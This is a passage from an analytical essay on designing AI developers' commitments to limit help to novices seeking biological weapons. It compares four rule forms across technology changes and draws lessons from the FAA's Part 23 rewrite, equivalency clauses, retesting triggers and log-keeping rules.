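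The choice of tasks can decide the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models from about the same time. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87, which would clearly fail a limit of 2. Even within the laboratory trial, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A developer that could pick the test after seeing these results would presumably pick completed laboratory work, so the commitment has to specify the tasks in advance.

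### Three changes, twelve results

Suppose the technology then changes in one of three ways. The developer adopts a new architecture, uses a new training method to add ability after the tests, or extends the model beyond the chat product to agents, internal use or released weights.

| Form | New architecture | Ability added after testing | Agents, internal use or released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
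| Prescriptive | May block a safer method | Protects less, with full compliance | No longer applies |
| Performance | Holds, with a new trial | Stops protecting until the next trial | Stops protecting outside chat |
| Management-based | Applies, but is harder to check | May not apply to an update | Misses internal use |
| General duty | Holds | Holds | Hard to check who caused the harm |

A new architecture weakens the four forms of the commitment least. Filter A reads text, so it probably still works if people still type requests and read answers. The new design might allow a better safeguard inside the model, but the developer would still have to run the old filter. The performance rule still works because the trial measures what people achieve, whatever is inside the model, although eight weeks of testing could delay a safer model. The management-based rule still applies, but reviewers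 who don't understand the new design can't judge the assessment as well. The general duty is unaffected.

Extra training after the tests is more serious. Filter A might stop the same share of harmful requests as before, but the answers that get past it are more useful. Some evidence suggests that this matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The errors had been an unplanned safeguard, like the treated timber in New Zealand's older houses, and none of the four rules would have preserved it.

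The same finding shows how a passed trial becomes outdated. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. A developer relying on it today would comply with the performance rule using evidence about models that few people still use. Under the management-based rule, the developer need not assess an update unless it counts as a "release". The general duty does better here because it covers whatever the model can do on the day of the harm.

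The third change weakens all four forms. The prescriptive rule mentions only the chat product. The performance rule's trial tested people who did the laboratory work themselves, so its results may not predict well what they could do with an agent. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where agents plan experiments and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs less skill. Turner adds that people still built, stocked and repaired the laboratory, and that the research doesn't show novices could do dangerous work there.

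The management-based rule would cover a new agent product or the publication of weights, since both are releases, but not internal use before a release. The general duty could be hard to enforce once weights are published, because anyone can run them on a private computer that keeps no records. An investigator might never learn whether a model was used, or which one.

The general duty has the best results in the table, mostly because it requires so little before someone is hurt, and the worst harm could still exceed what the company can pay. Small changes of wording would alter several results. For instance, applying the prescriptive rule "in every product and in internal use" would extend it to agents and employees. The performance rule's goal still makes sense in all three columns, but the evidence behind it goes out of date. Regulators in other industries have developed ways to deal with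 both gaps in wording and outdated evidence.

### Equivalency clauses

The prescriptive rule could require "Filter A, or another safeguard that stops at least as many harmful requests". The developer could then adopt a better safeguard without breaking or rewriting its promise.

For a danger this severe, the developer should probably have to convince an outside reviewer that the replacement filter is as good as the old one before switching, since critics would need access to both to prove that the new one was worse.

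Slow reviews can still discourage new designs, though. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, has long been able to accept a design that doesn't literally comply with a rule if other features provide an "equivalent level of safety". According to the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), findings of equivalent safety and similar procedures took so long that many companies saw avoiding new designs as the only way to limit their business risk. The National Academies add that inspections take longer when firms use different methods, because inspectors can't follow one checklist.

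A developer could use an equivalency clause to loosen its commitment in small steps. Suppose Filter A stops 95 percent of harmful requests, and a replacement counts as equivalent if it comes within 2 percentage points of the filter before it. After five replacements, the filter might stop only 85 percent, and three times as many harmful requests would get through. Comparing every replacement with Filter A would prevent this drift, but Filter A gets worse as attackers learn to beat it, so matching it becomes easier. A fixed requirement to stop 95 percent of current attacks avoids both problems and turns the clause into a performance standard.

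### Approved methods that can change: the Part 23 rewrite

Another way to keep a commitment current is to fix the goal and keep a separate, revisable list of accepted ways to meet it. The FAA did this when it rewrote Part 23, its rules for aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds or less.

The old rules sorted small aircraft partly by weight and engine type, because these had been a good guide to how complex an aircraft was. When manufacturers began building light, high-performance aircraft, the FAA added stricter requirements, some of which also ended up applying to simple aircraft. The new rules, in force since August 2017, sort aircraft by performance and risk and mostly state required results. For example, *Aviation Certification* (2020), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the FAA replaced 32 detailed regulations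 on instruments and equipment with one, which requires markings that are easy to see and make each instrument's function clear.

To show that it has met the goal, a manufacturer must use a method that the FAA has accepted, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accepted means of compliance* (2016). Most of these methods come from a committee of ASTM International, a standards body, that includes manufacturers and regulators. A company can also propose its own method or follow the old prescriptive rules. When ASTM updates a standard, the FAA can accept the new edition by publishing a notice, without amending its regulation. Montgomery and colleagues consider this adaptability a key benefit of the FAA's approach.

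The FAA's review of compliance methods began slowly. Its *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018) approved the first 63 methods, 46 as published and 17 with changes. The FAA then went more than two years without accepting or rejecting any ASTM standard, partly because it had moved the person coordinating the reviews to other work. ASTM issued four updates in that time. One applicant told the GAO that full approval of its own method had taken two years.

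AVweb's *NTSB, Manufacturers Weigh In On Part 23 Changes* reported in 2016 that some manufacturers had warned the new rules might make certification slower and more expensive. The first programme to use the rules was the Cessna SkyCourier, and its team needed just over 18 months to write the certification plan, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Showing Compliance in an Amendment 64 World*. FAA staff were unsure how much detail to ask for. Some also checked designs against the old rules, in case a proposed method had left out something important. The old rules were still useful as a record of what engineers had learned, the kind of knowledge that New Zealand lost.

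Later results are better. In March 2025 the FAA told the GAO that approval times had fallen under the new rules and that it had not needed to issue any special conditions or exemptions, which it uses when a rule doesn't fit a design. This is a real gain for new technology, although the lack of exemptions is partly due to the rules' broad wording, which leaves less to exempt designs from. Nobody knows yet whether the aircraft are safer, because so few are in service that the FAA expects to wait "quite some time" before it can compare accident trends.

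Even a good safety record would be hard to attribute to the change in the form of the rules, because the FAA also tightened its requirements on icing and loss of control. The FAA forecast $17.9 million in safety benefits and $9.9 million in cost savings, and linked the safety improvement to the stricter requirements.

The list of accepted methods also lags behind the newest technology. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), effective from 18 November, is meant for traditional aircraft. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) had already explained that unmanned aircraft and vertical-takeoff aircraft may need their own methods. The goals can cover such designs, but manufacturers still have to persuade the FAA one project at a time.

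An AI commitment could use the same structure, with a fixed promise about novices and a separate list of accepted trials, tasks and filters. When a test no longer suited newer models, a reviewer could replace it without reopening the question of how much help is too much. This would fix much of what the second column lists as problems with the performance rule, if someone kept the list of tests and filters up to date.

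It would also give a developer a way to weaken the promise without the public noticing. The public reads the goal, but the methods determine what the developer has to do, as England found with Approved Document B. The FAA guards against this by keeping final approval. Namowitz, writing for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that revised standards are not automatically approved. In its 2026 list, the FAA accepts one ASTM guide only if "must" replaces "should" throughout, and it rejects many of the tables in another standard that set out which requirements apply to which aircraft. An AI developer that writes its own list and approves its own changes has no such check.

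### Events that trigger retesting

In aviation, approval also effectively lapses when the design changes. A manufacturer that alters its own aircraft needs an amended certificate, and anyone who modifies an existing aircraft needs a supplemental one. The FAA estimated that these changes made up 21 of the 32 projects it had completed or was working on under the new rules as of July 2020.

The triggers for the weapons commitment should include the start of internal use and the publication of weights, as well as new weights, tools and users. These triggers would close most of the gaps in the performance-based and management-based rows.

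Nobody can repeat a trial with 1,000 people after each update, but a developer could run a cheap computer-based test on every version and repeat the trial once the score had risen by, say, 5 percent since the last trial. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so testing the model by itself may overstate what novices can do, which is the safer error for an early warning.

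If the developer compared each update only with the one before it, ten improvements of 3 percent would never trigger a trial, although together they would raise the score by 34 percent. A developer could also choose a test that its models already pass almost perfectly, which would leave the score little room to rise. Or it could limit the trigger to "significant" changes and decide for itself what is significant. A maximum age for the evidence, such as one year, would limit the damage in all three cases.

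Retesting can't help once the weights are public, because the developer can't recall them. The last useful test comes before publication, and testers should assume that users will remove the safety filters. Hong and colleagues used models without such filters, so their design is a reasonable starting point. A realistic test would also have experts retrain the model first, since some users will do so.

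### Fixed minimum rules

The FAA turned much of Part 23 into goals but kept the existing sections on cockpit voice recorders, flight data recorders and maintenance instructions, with only small corrections. Investigators presumably benefit from knowing what a recorder will contain, whoever built the aircraft.

Record-keeping would suit a fixed rule in AI too. The developer could promise to keep logs of requests, answers and agents' actions for a set period, in every product it runs and in internal use. This would partly fix the general duty's weakness, because investigators could trace harm through any system the developer controls, though not through published weights. Another fixed rule could forbid publishing the weights of any model that hasn't passed the trial without filters.

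A prescriptive rule is better suited to requiring logs than to requiring Filter A, because logs are useful whatever the next attack looks like. It could probably also safely require some screening on every channel, if it leaves the choice of filter open.

A fixed minimum can weaken a commitment if it is treated as all that the commitment requires. After a disaster, a developer could show that it had kept every log and run every required filter, and argue that it owed nothing more. The National Academies list the defences open to a firm among the choices lawmakers make when they design liability. If following the fixed rules is a complete defence, the general duty no longer covers dangers that those rules miss, and the developer would escape liability for more dangers as the rules went out of date.
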